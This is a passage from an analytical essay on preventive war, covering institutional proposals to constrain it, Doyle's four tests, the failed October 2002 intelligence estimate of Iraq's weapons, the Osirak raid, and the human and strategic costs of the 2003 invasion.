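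One objection is that strong states would not submit. Buchanan and Keohane foresaw that a powerful country might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so they suggested that it deposit the money with a third party beforehand, as in the 1981 agreements that ended the US-Iran hostage crisis. The Council could stop a permanent member from vetoing the review of its own war by agreeing in advance to treat votes on the review and the penalties as procedural, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. If a veto blocked the original request, the government could take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own checks before and after the war.

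All of this assumes that strong states have joined. Critics cited by Banta, among them the historian of political thought Richard Tuck, argue that the scheme could bind them only if something close to a world government enforced it. Buchanan replied that powerful states have a reason to accept limits because they need allies and credibility. The Gulf War offers some support. Buchanan and Keohane note that other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of that war, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying over 80 per cent for the 2003 war. But the United States invaded in 2003 anyway, so the prospect of financial help was not enough to restrain it.

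The philosopher David Luban, who fears that a general permission for preventive war would license too many wars, said more simply than Banta that the needed institutions do not exist and may not for a long time. Banta doubts that they would do enough even if they existed. He imagines the invasion of Iraq taking place under such a scheme and concludes that the scheme would still not have dealt adequately with the harm that followed.

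Better evidence would not settle who may be killed, either. Steven Lee's *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) argues that Buchanan and Keohane had not shown how the target of a preventive war could be liable to attack. Buchanan later argued, according to Banta, that preventive force can be self-defence against people who are "wrongfully imposing a dire risk". That describes leaders plotting an attack much better than their soldiers. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme also compensates people only for wars that turn out to be unjustified. If McMahan is right about quarantine, innocent victims are owed something even when the war was justified.

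### Doyle's four tests

The political scientist Michael Doyle, who had worked for Kofi Annan at the UN, wanted standards that a government could use without waiting for new institutions. He set them out in lectures in 2006 and in his book *Striking First*. In a debate that the Carnegie Council published under the same title in 2008, he said Webster's test was so strict that he could find only one case that came close to meeting it, the Dutch action against Japan on 8 December 1941. He thought the Bush doctrine was much too loose, because each state would judge for itself what threatened it.

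Wachter, in *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*, summarises the four tests:

- **Lethality:** how much harm the threatened attack would do to lives and property.
- **Likelihood:** how probable the attack is. Doyle would look at a government's threats and past aggression as well as its power.
- **Legitimacy:** whether the response is proportionate, uses the least force necessary and follows deliberation with other states.
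- **Legality:** whether the response stays as close to the law as possible. Doyle also asks whether the other side has broken the law, for example by acquiring its weapons illegally.

Banta describes the tests as multiplicative, meaning that a high score on one can make up for a lower score on another. Doyle, however, wanted governments to build up a set of examples and argue from them rather than apply a formula. He approved of the 1962 blockade of Cuba but thought an invasion would have been unjustified. The 2003 Iraq War failed the tests because sanctions were working, which made the war unnecessary. Doyle thought keeping WMD from Saddam Hussein was worthwhile, and he praised the sanctions for doing that.

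Doyle also set out a procedure for a hypothetical case in which a terrorist group has attacked American embassies, announced that it will strike again and bought a nuclear weapon, and the country sheltering it will not act. The president should tell Congress and then take the evidence to the Security Council. If a member casts an unjustified veto, the president should ask Congress to declare war, then make a last attempt at diplomacy before ordering a strike designed to spare civilians. Afterwards, a national and an international commission should each investigate what the president did.

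McMahan agreed with most of this but wanted to add liability as a fifth test. Doyle's legality test partly covers liability, since it takes account of what the other state has done, but a state can break a treaty without its soldiers knowing. McMahan also observed that the cases Doyle discussed included sanctions, a blockade and a raid on a building. None involved deliberate attacks on people who were clearly not liable, mainly because none was really a preventive war.

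Harold Koh, a lawyer and former American official, argued in the Carnegie Council debate that leaders could manipulate all four tests. He had spent three days in meetings with the North Korean leader Kim Jong-il in 2000, and he said a clever lawyer could have used the tests to justify attacking Kim, who had terrible weapons and made many threats. Koh preferred a flat ban on striking first without the UN Security Council's approval. A leader who broke the ban in an emergency would have to plead necessity afterwards, like a driver who runs a red light to avoid hitting a bus full of children.

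Doyle answered that Koh's position would encourage a president to decide alone and think up excuses later. But both men accept that a leader may have to break the law in an extreme case and must then answer for it. They disagree about whether to write down in advance what would count as a good reason. Koh worries that leaders would treat the list as permission, while Doyle thinks that having to argue from it before acting would expose a weak case.

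The run-up to the Iraq war suggests that the order in which a president goes to Congress and the Security Council also matters. Before the Gulf War, Koh noted, the first President Bush obtained a Security Council resolution and then asked Congress for authority to enforce it, so the resolution limited what he could do. In 2002 his son went to Congress first. Once Congress had authorised force, Koh argued, the administration had little reason to worry about what the Council decided. Doyle's procedure also begins with Congress, but it delays the vote on war until the Council has heard the evidence.

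## How the Iraq weapons estimate went wrong

Congress authorised force against Iraq in October 2002, days after the American intelligence agencies finished an estimate of Iraq's weapons. Almost every important judgement in it was wrong. President Bush later asked the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out why. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) said that the agencies had been "dead wrong". Few governments have examined a false positive so thoroughly, so the case is good evidence of how well anyone can assess a distant threat.

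### What the agencies told Congress

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative kind of report the American intelligence agencies write, and gives their joint view. Senators asked for one on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in September 2002, during the debate about war, and the agencies had about three weeks to write it. The Senate Intelligence Committee noted in its 2004 inquiry, in a chapter on *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, that the agencies had never written one on that subject before.

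In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), they made three main claims:

- Iraq had chemical weapons, probably between 100 and 500 metric tons of agent, and was making more.
- Iraq had biological weapons, and mobile plants in which it could produce them.
- In the view of most agencies, Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 if nobody stopped it.

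The agencies also stated how confident they were. The White House declassified these passages in July 2003, and the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints them. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence in the nuclear forecast. They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes, a belief that would lead an analyst to give little weight to a search that found nothing.

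The intelligence agencies had low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam would use WMD, whether he would secretly attack the United States, and whether he would give weapons to al-Qaeda in desperation. The case for preventive war depended on these questions at least as much as on the weapons. The agencies' best guess was that Saddam was avoiding secret attacks on the United States because they would strengthen the case for war, but would probably attempt them if he thought an invasion was coming.

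Some agencies dissented from parts of the estimate. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed a full effort to build nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy rejected the main piece of nuclear evidence, and the Air Force doubted that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. But in the key judgements, no agency dissented from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

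The CIA released a more confident version of the estimate to the public. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two texts in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). They found that the CIA had cut the words "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, removed the confidence levels and replaced the names of dissenting agencies with phrases such as "most analysts believe". But it had also cut a few alarming claims, including one that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered germs.

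### Centrifuges or rockets?

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength alloy tubes. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were casings for artillery rockets.

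The Energy Department had the better technical argument. According to *Case Study*, the WMD Commission's chapter on Iraq, the tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as the 81 mm rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They would also have made poor centrifuges, since Iraq's best prototype from before the Gulf War could enrich uranium four or five times as fast. Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 of these centrifuges to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run that many.

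The National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's experts on conventional weapons, said the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. This opinion made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Energy Department had published them a year earlier. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, on the grounds that it did not need them because the tubes were for centrifuges.

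Analysts also thought Iraq was paying a suspiciously high price, up to $17.50 a tube, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

Every agency agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, and the CIA pointed this out to policymakers. But that agreement was weak evidence that Iraq was building centrifuges. Analysts needed to ask how much more likely Iraq was to buy such tubes if it was building centrifuges than if it was only building rockets. Iraq already made a rocket out of exactly these tubes, so it had a reason to buy them whether or not it was building centrifuges.

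The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports about African uranium that the other agencies gave little weight. Its analyst told the commission that nobody had pressured the department, but that it "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding the programme.

### The Niger papers

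The uranium story came from three reports that a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. One contained what it called the "verbatim text" of an agreement under which Niger would sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. Vice President Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent a retired ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson he knew of no such sale. He also said that in 1999 Iraqi visitors had wanted to discuss trade, which he took to mean uranium, and that he had let the matter drop because of UN sanctions.

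On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of documents about an alleged deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger. State Department analysts soon suspected a forgery. The CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies for months, and meanwhile the agency kept answering questions about the deal without mentioning the State Department's doubts. On 28 January 2003 Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Saddam had recently sought uranium in Africa.

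The IAEA saw that the papers were fakes as soon as it received them. They contained misspelled words and forged signatures, and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its three original reports came from the same forgeries, and withdrew them in April 2003, after the invasion had begun.

The British government said that it had other intelligence for its claim that Iraq had sought uranium abroad, and Lord Butler's review of British intelligence accepted in 2004 that the claim was well founded. The Iraq Survey Group, however, found no evidence that Iraq had done so after 1991. It did find a letter from May 2001 in which Iraqi diplomats in Nairobi reported turning down a Ugandan businessman who had offered them uranium.

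### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

Nearly everything the agencies believed about Iraq's mobile germ plants came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany and was known to the Americans by the codename Curveball. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports based on what he had told German intelligence. It did not try to check his honesty, because it saw itself as only a "conduit" for his information.

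The Germans would not let the Americans question the source, and said he spoke no English. But an American official who met him once, in May 2000, for a medical test to see whether he had been exposed to biological agents, found that he spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover. By early 2001 his German handlers were calling him "out of control". In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that much of his story was probably true, but that some of his behaviour was typical of people who make things up.

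Satellite photographs also conflicted with the story, because they showed a wall across the path that the trucks supposedly used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

In the October estimate, the agencies attributed their claim about the mobile plants to Curveball and three other sources, who had each given one report. An Iraqi exile group had supplied one of the three. The Pentagon had already warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it had failed to withdraw his report. Another of the three took back his story after the war.

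That autumn the head of the CIA division that dealt with Germany had lunch with a German intelligence official. According to the division head, the official called Curveball crazy and said he might be a fabricator. One of the division's officers argued at a CIA meeting on 19 December that nobody should rely on Curveball. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and won the argument.

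The head of the division says he also warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, before Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke to the Security Council. McLaughlin told the commission that he did not remember any such warning and would never have let the information into the speech if he had received one. Powell was trying to remove weak claims from his draft, but nobody told him about the doubts. On 5 February 2003, he described the mobile laboratories to the Council.

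Travel records later showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq when he claimed to have been working at a germ plant. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had invented the story.

### Trucks at ammunition depots

Throughout the 1990s the agencies thought that Iraq could quickly restart production of chemical weapons, but did not think it had. They changed their minds in 2002, mainly because satellites had photographed tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of that type to carry chemical weapons in the 1980s.

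Analysts took the trucks as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. From the number of trucks, they inferred that the army already had the weapons, and from that they concluded that Iraq must have resumed production within the past year. If each of these three steps were 80 per cent likely, given the one before, the conclusion would be only about 51 per cent likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The commission called building one inference on another "layering" and complained that analysts had not carried the doubt from each step to the next.

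The first step was the weakest, because such trucks could also carry water or help put out fires. The apparent increase in activity may simply have reflected more frequent photography. In March 2002 the United States began photographing suspect sites and depots in Iraq much more often, and analysts started noticing more trucks that same month. They did not know that the photography had increased.

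Informants added little useful information. One described a castor oil factory that he said could produce the nerve agent sarin. Castor beans yield ricin, not sarin, so analysts assumed he meant a factory that could make both. Another claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised this as absurd but kept his claims about nerve gas.

A CIA analyst also told the commission that much of the confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons "was built on the BW confidence", meaning the confidence that it had biological weapons. That confidence came largely from Curveball, so his fabrications also made the chemical case look stronger.

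### Three reports or one?

A rough calculation shows how much damage this kind of dependence does. Suppose an analyst puts the odds that a country has a weapon at 1 to 1. Three reports then arrive, each four times as likely to appear if the weapon exists as if it does not.

If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four. That makes the odds 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, and the probability that the weapon exists is 64/65, about 98 per cent. But if all three repeat the same informant, the second and third add no evidence, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80 per cent. An analyst who doesn't notice the shared source thinks the chance of error is under 2 per cent when it is 20 per cent.

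The mistake also makes later evidence less effective. Suppose inspectors search a site where they would have a 50 per cent chance of finding something if the weapon existed. Finding nothing halves the odds that it exists. After four such searches, starting odds of 4 to 1 fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent, but starting odds of 64 to 1 fall only to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

The same caution applies to the searches. If a government has hidden everything in one place that no inspector would think of, four empty searches are little more informative than one. The analysts believed more or less this about Iraq. The CIA told a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches" by the UN showed how well Iraq had hidden its mobile plants. On that assumption, an empty search is equally likely whether or not the weapons exist, so even many empty searches give no reason to change the estimate.

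Presidents can make the same error, even though real evidence does not come with numbers and Curveball's reports were not exact copies of one another. The commission found that Bush's daily briefing gave an impression of confirmation by covering the same subject repeatedly in short articles, even when all the information came from one source.

### What the inspectors knew before the invasion

After UN inspectors returned to Iraq, they could visit sites that the intelligence agencies had only photographed. On 7 March 2003, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that his staff had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. They had concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the Niger papers were not authentic.

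Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, was less reassuring. In January he had said that Iraq still did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. By March he reported more cooperation and no evidence of mobile laboratories, but Iraq still had not explained what had happened to all its old anthrax and nerve agent. Iraq had also begun to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which, as the intelligence agencies had correctly judged, could fly farther than the UN allowed. Blix told the Council that the remaining work would take months, rather than weeks or years.

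IAEA inspectors had publicly discredited the main evidence for a nuclear programme twelve days before the invasion, but the American government did not change its position. On 16 March Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. He had some reason to be sceptical, since the IAEA had missed a large Iraqi programme before 1991, but this time the inspectors had examined the actual rockets and documents.

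The chemical and biological claims were harder to settle because inspectors cannot search every building in a country. More months of inspections would have left some doubt, but they would probably have exposed more bad tips and made it harder for analysts to keep treating each empty building as proof of good concealment.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The postwar search confirmed most of what the inspectors had begun to suspect. Iraq's ability to restart its nuclear programme had declined since 1991. The army had wanted the tubes for rockets. Its odd insistence on very precise tubes had encouraged the theory that they were for centrifuges. That insistence seems to have come from engineers who were afraid of their boss and hoped tighter specifications would make the rockets more accurate. American officials had said that two trailers were mobile biological weapons plants, but the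 trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons. Several Iraqi generals and defence officials believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons, although they knew nothing about it themselves. An American spy on the Iraqi general staff might therefore have sincerely reported that Iraq had the weapons.

The group also looked for signs that Saddam was acting on his wish to rearm once sanctions ended. In the late 1990s he had raised the pay of scientists who had once worked on the nuclear programme, and some repairs to the chemical industry would have been useful for weapons. But the group found no link between these measures and an active weapons programme. Much of what it learned about his wishes came from interviews with captured officials, which a government deciding whether to start a war does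 not have.

### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

Iraq behaved as if it still had weapons partly because Saddam had most of them destroyed in secret in the summer of 1991. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* explains that his officials did not keep the records that would have proved the destruction. Inspectors knew roughly what Iraq had produced but could not account for all of it.

In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer explains that sanctions would continue if Iraq kept up its denials, but that admitting more would prove its earlier declarations false and probably wouldn't end the sanctions either. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons before the Gulf War. American officials and many inspectors concluded that it must have more to hide.

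The same thing happened with small items. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), a passage posted online, describes how inspectors seemed to have forgotten about a machine for making centrifuge parts. Iraq did not mention it because doing so would only have raised the question of what else was missing.

Saddam did not fully control his officials. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar by Braut-Hegghammer, they kept acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Hussein Kamil, who defected that month, told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. American officials later cited his defection as evidence that Iraq had them, according to E-International Relations.

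A rival explanation is that Saddam was bluffing. *Beware of Dog*, which draws on his interrogations after his capture, argues that he wanted Iran and other enemies to think he might still be dangerous. That may explain some of his ambiguity, but Iraq repeatedly told the UN that it had no WMD, including in a declaration of about 12,000 pages in December 2002. Saddam is unlikely to have issued such extensive denials if his main aim was to frighten Iran.

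Saddam also had little reason to expect any benefit from honesty. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that the main obstacle to full disclosure was that Baghdad did not believe Washington would ever lift sanctions. A 1998 American law had made it official policy to support his removal.

The agencies treated Iraq's evasions as evidence of weapons, but a government that had disarmed secretly, lied about its past and feared an invasion would have been evasive too. Threatening preventive war makes even a government without weapons more likely to be evasive, so evasion becomes weaker evidence of weapons.

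### Three explanations of the failure

The WMD Commission blamed poor collection and poor analysis. It thought it was reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, but over the years analysts had come to presume that it did, and they eventually demanded proof that it did not. The Senate committee had found in July 2004 that most of the key judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. Butler's review, published the same month, found that British officials had relied on their intelligence more than its quality justified. He found no evidence of deliberate distortion.

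The political scientist Robert Jervis, a longtime CIA consultant, was more forgiving. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that Iraq's past behaviour made it most sensible to assume that the country had WMD. In 1991 the agencies had discovered that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought, and they did not want to underestimate it again. Jervis thought that better analysis would have made them less certain, but would probably not have led them to the truth. His point is supported by the fact that even the State Department's bureau, the most sceptical agency, did not dissent on chemical and biological weapons.

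Others put more of the blame on politicians. Paul Pillar was the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East when the agencies wrote the estimate. In an article quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), he argued that a president who had read it would have found that it contradicted his case for war. The estimate suggested that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States or arm terrorists unless it invaded Iraq. Pfiffner, in *Intelligence and Decision Making before the War with Iraq*, adds that Bush never held a formal meeting on whether to go to war, and that his administration claimed more certainty than the evidence justified.

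The timing supports them, since Cheney said in a speech on 26 August 2002, five weeks before the estimate, that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had WMD. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), Joshua Rovner argues that leaders are most tempted to bend intelligence once they have publicly committed to a controversial policy, because they then need the agencies to appear to agree.

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgement. The commission acknowledged in an endnote that Bush's order creating it did not authorise it to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence, so the finding does not clear them. It also reported that analysts expected a war and felt that challenges to the conventional wisdom would be unwelcome. After the invasion, two analysts who wanted the CIA to correct its assessments had to leave their unit.

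Later inquiries did examine what politicians had said. In June 2008 the Senate committee reported that many of the administration's statements about WMD had matched the intelligence, although they left out the disagreements. But it found that the intelligence had not supported the administration's suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and had contradicted the claim that Saddam was ready to give terrorists WMD for attacks on the United States. In Britain, Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It also faulted the failure to challenge the flawed intelligence.

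Analysts' assumptions explain why the agencies believed Iraq had the weapons, but not why officials went beyond the agencies' judgments on al-Qaeda, or why the inspectors' results in March 2003 made so little difference. Politicians are more likely responsible for both. Historians also disagree about how much the estimate affected the decision to invade. Stieb, in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), divides them into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. If the second group is right, a better estimate might not have stopped the war.

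### Was the fault in the intelligence or in the doctrine?

Defenders of the Bush doctrine can accept all of this and still say the principle was sound, just as an operation based on a faulty scan doesn't show that surgery is wrong. On this view, governments should improve their intelligence and keep the option of striking early.

The agencies made avoidable mistakes, and some officials noticed them at the time. Bush behaved differently when he had a more careful estimate. He recalls in his memoir *Decision Points* that Israel asked him in 2007 to bomb the reactor at al Kibar in Syria. The CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, and he declined.

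But preventive war needs information that is particularly hard to get. A few tons of chemical agent in a warehouse are harder to find than a reactor, which is large and stays in one place, and photographs don't show a ruler's intentions. Two years after the invasion, the WMD Commission told Bush that the United States still knew "disturbingly little" about the weapons programmes of many of its most dangerous adversaries, and even less about their intentions.

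Uncertainty about Saddam's intentions matters more to the estimated risk of an attack than the error about his weapons. Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance that Saddam, if he had WMD, would attack the United States or help someone else to. If the agencies were 98 per cent sure he had them, the chance of an attack was 4.9 per cent. If they had noticed that their sources were not independent and had said 80 per cent, the chance would have been only slightly lower, at 4 per cent. But if they were 98 per cent sure of the weapons and the chance that he would use them was 20 per cent rather than 5, the chance of an attack rises to 19.6 per cent, above the 10 per cent threshold in the earlier example of the expected-harm rule. The agencies had low confidence in their judgement of his intentions, and inspectors could not have checked it.

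The doctrine also affects how people treat the evidence. Under an imminence rule, a government that finds no attack orders and no troops or missiles on the move has a reason not to strike. Under the 2002 strategy, the absence of such signs no longer counted for much. A government that thinks waiting is the greatest danger will also find it hard to wait for inspectors, and in Iraq the inspectors were the people most likely to discover the mistake.

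Some supporters of the war rely on Saddam's intentions instead. In their view, as Rovner (2019) summarises it, Saddam was still interested in WMD, so removing him was all the more necessary. The Iraq Survey Group's findings give that argument some support, but it justifies war over what a ruler might do if sanctions ended, while they were still in place. It would also apply to any hostile government that once had such weapons and wants them again.

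A defender of the doctrine could repair it by requiring independent sources, an honest estimate of intentions, and a pause whenever inspectors are making progress. The repaired doctrine would have been much safer in 2003, but it would not have permitted the invasion of Iraq.

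## What early strikes achieved in Iraq and Iran

Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a better test than the 2003 invasion of whether an early strike reduces a danger when the target is real, because nobody doubted that the reactor existed. Iraq tried much harder to build a bomb after the raid than before it, though supporters of preventive force often cite the raid as their best example.

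### Osirak and the secret programme

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad, that Iraq had bought from France in 1976. Israel wanted to strike before it started running. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician, though philosophical discussions sometimes treat it as bloodless. That toll is small compared with a war's, but the technician was working on a reactor open to international inspectors, and it is hard to see what he had done to make himself liable to attack.

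Twelve days later, the Security Council condemned the raid, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to the IAEA.

Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid and began a secret one because of it. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, she adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to give its scientists experience that would be useful if it later acquired an uninspected reactor, not to make plutonium for bombs there. The new programme was badly run, but it had brought Iraq to the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon by the time the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it.

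The opposing view is that the raid delayed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. France never rebuilt the reactor, and Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, which Braut-Hegghammer agrees was harder and slower. Iraq still had no bomb when Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, defense secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the commander of the Israeli air force for making the American task easier.

Both accounts can be true, because a raid can delay a bomb and also make it more likely eventually. Suppose that without a raid, there is a 30 per cent chance that a ruler will order a weapons programme, which would take eight years to produce a bomb. A raid raises that chance to 80 per cent but forces him to use a method that takes twelve. The raid therefore cuts the chance of a bomb from 30 per cent to zero between years eight and twelve, but raises it from 30 per cent to 80 after that.

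In this example, the raid is worthwhile only if something else stops the programme during the four extra years. The Gulf War stopped Iraq's programme, but that war happened because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

Osirak also may not have given Iraq much of a head start. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been present, and if they had caught Iraq making plutonium, France could have cut off the fuel. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* concludes that the raid met Israel's stated goal of destroying the reactor, but was arguably a strategic failure if the aim was to make Israel safer in the long run. I think that is about right, although a government that distrusted both France and the inspectors had some reason to disagree.

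### What happened after other attacks

Braut-Hegghammer counts Osirak as one of only three attacks aimed specifically at nuclear sites. The other two are the sabotage of a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942–43 and Israel's destruction of the Syrian reactor near al Kibar in 2007.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, a larger sample because it included raids made during wider wars, such as the Iran–Iraq War. They found some evidence that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks did worse, because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann and Kreps also noticed that the successful attacks came well before a nuclear threat was imminent. Attacks that early have the weakest legal justification, so a state that waits for a good legal case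 may wait too long for the strike to work.

This is the best statistical support for preventive strikes, and it is weak. A study of 16 attacks cannot separate the effect of a strike from everything else that was happening to the country. Governments also choose their targets. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked at every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or otherwise act aggressively. If the most determined governments are the ones attacked, their programmes may recover quickly because of that determination, and a simple comparison with countries that were not attacked would make strikes look less effective than they are.

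Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the nuclear programme is. A country that has only begun research may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may struggle to find another supplier. One that has mastered the whole process of making nuclear fuel can rebuild sooner, and has officials and scientists with a stake in doing so. In 2011 she cited Iran as a country that had the technology but whose leaders had not agreed to build a bomb, and warned that an attack might speed up their decision.

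Syria fits the first half of this hypothesis. It never rebuilt the reactor, and Islamic State later seized the surrounding region during the civil war. Al Kibar is probably a better example than Osirak for supporters of early strikes. But the civil war began less than four years after the raid and would have made rebuilding very difficult anyway.

### The human cost of the Iraq war

The 2003 invasion removed Saddam Hussein from power within weeks, and he could never rebuild his weapons programmes. The number of people who died as a result is much less certain, and estimates depend heavily on the method.

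Iraq Body Count, a volunteer project based in Britain, counts deaths that appear in news reports and in hospital, morgue and official records. It put violent deaths from 2003 to 2011 at about 162,000, of which 79 per cent were civilians. Such a count includes few deaths that did not happen, but it misses unreported deaths and leaves out people who died because hospitals or water supplies had failed.

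Other researchers sent interviewers to randomly chosen neighbourhoods to ask families who had died. Some of these surveys estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those expected at the prewar death rate. Gilbert Burnham and colleagues published the most disputed of them in *The Lancet* in 2006. They visited 1,849 households and found that the annual death rate had risen from 5.5 per thousand people before the invasion to 13.3 after it. An increase of 7.8 per thousand, in a population of about 26 million over a little more than three years, comes to roughly 655,000 deaths. The margin of error was about 393,000 to 943,000.

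The Iraqi government and the World Health Organization ran a much larger survey of 9,345 households, published in 2008. It covered almost the same period and found about 151,000 violent deaths, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. Burnham's team had estimated about 601,000, roughly four times as many. The larger survey deserves more trust. Burnham's estimate rested on about 300 reported violent deaths, each representing some 2,000 nationwide, and his university later disciplined him for departing from the approved data-collection procedure. But the larger survey's estimate may be too low, since its interviewers could not reach some of the most dangerous areas and families may have hidden deaths from people working for the government.

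A third survey, which Amy Hagopian and colleagues published in 2013, covered 2003 to 2011. They estimated about 405,000 excess deaths, and raised the total to nearly half a million to allow for families who had fled. They attributed more than 60 per cent of the deaths to violence. Their range was wide, from 48,000 to 751,000, partly because people were recalling events from up to ten years earlier.

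The safest conclusion is that violence killed at least 150,000 people and that the full toll may be several times higher. American and allied forces killed a minority of them. Iraq Body Count attributes about 13 per cent of the civilian deaths it recorded directly to the coalition, and insurgents, militias and criminals killed many of the rest. Who did the killing matters more for deciding who is guilty of murder than for judging proportionality, because a government that destroys a state has to consider what armed groups will do when nobody is in control.

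Supporters of the war reply that Saddam had killed huge numbers of Iraqis and might have done so again. The surveys can't rule this out, because they compare the war with the last months or years of his rule, when he was not massacring people on the scale of the 1980s. But the case for invading was mainly about preventing a future WMD attack. Under the expected-harm rule, if the chance of such an attack was 5 per cent, a war that killed 150,000 people would have to prevent an attack that would kill three million for the expected lives saved to equal the lives lost.

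About 4,500 American troops also died. In late 2002 the White House budget director expected the war to cost $50 billion to $60 billion. In 2023 Brown University's Costs of War project put American spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion, or $2.9 trillion including future care for veterans. The war also gave terrorists a country to fight in, though it was supposed to keep WMD away from them. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq became powerful during the occupation. Islamic State grew out of that branch, and part of the American spending went on fighting it.

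### What North Korea and Iran concluded

The invasion was also meant to deter other governments from pursuing WMD. In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the Bush administration claimed some of the credit. The timing supports that claim, since Libyan officials approached Britain about their weapons just before the invasion began. But Libya had been trying to get sanctions lifted since the 1990s.

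In April 2003 North Korea's foreign ministry said that disarming under inspection had helped to bring on the Iraq war, and that only a powerful deterrent could prevent an attack. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Its nuclear programme was already decades old when the United States invaded Iraq, and it had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty two months earlier. But the invasion gave the government an argument against disarming, which it repeated after rebels backed by NATO aircraft overthrew and killed the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011.

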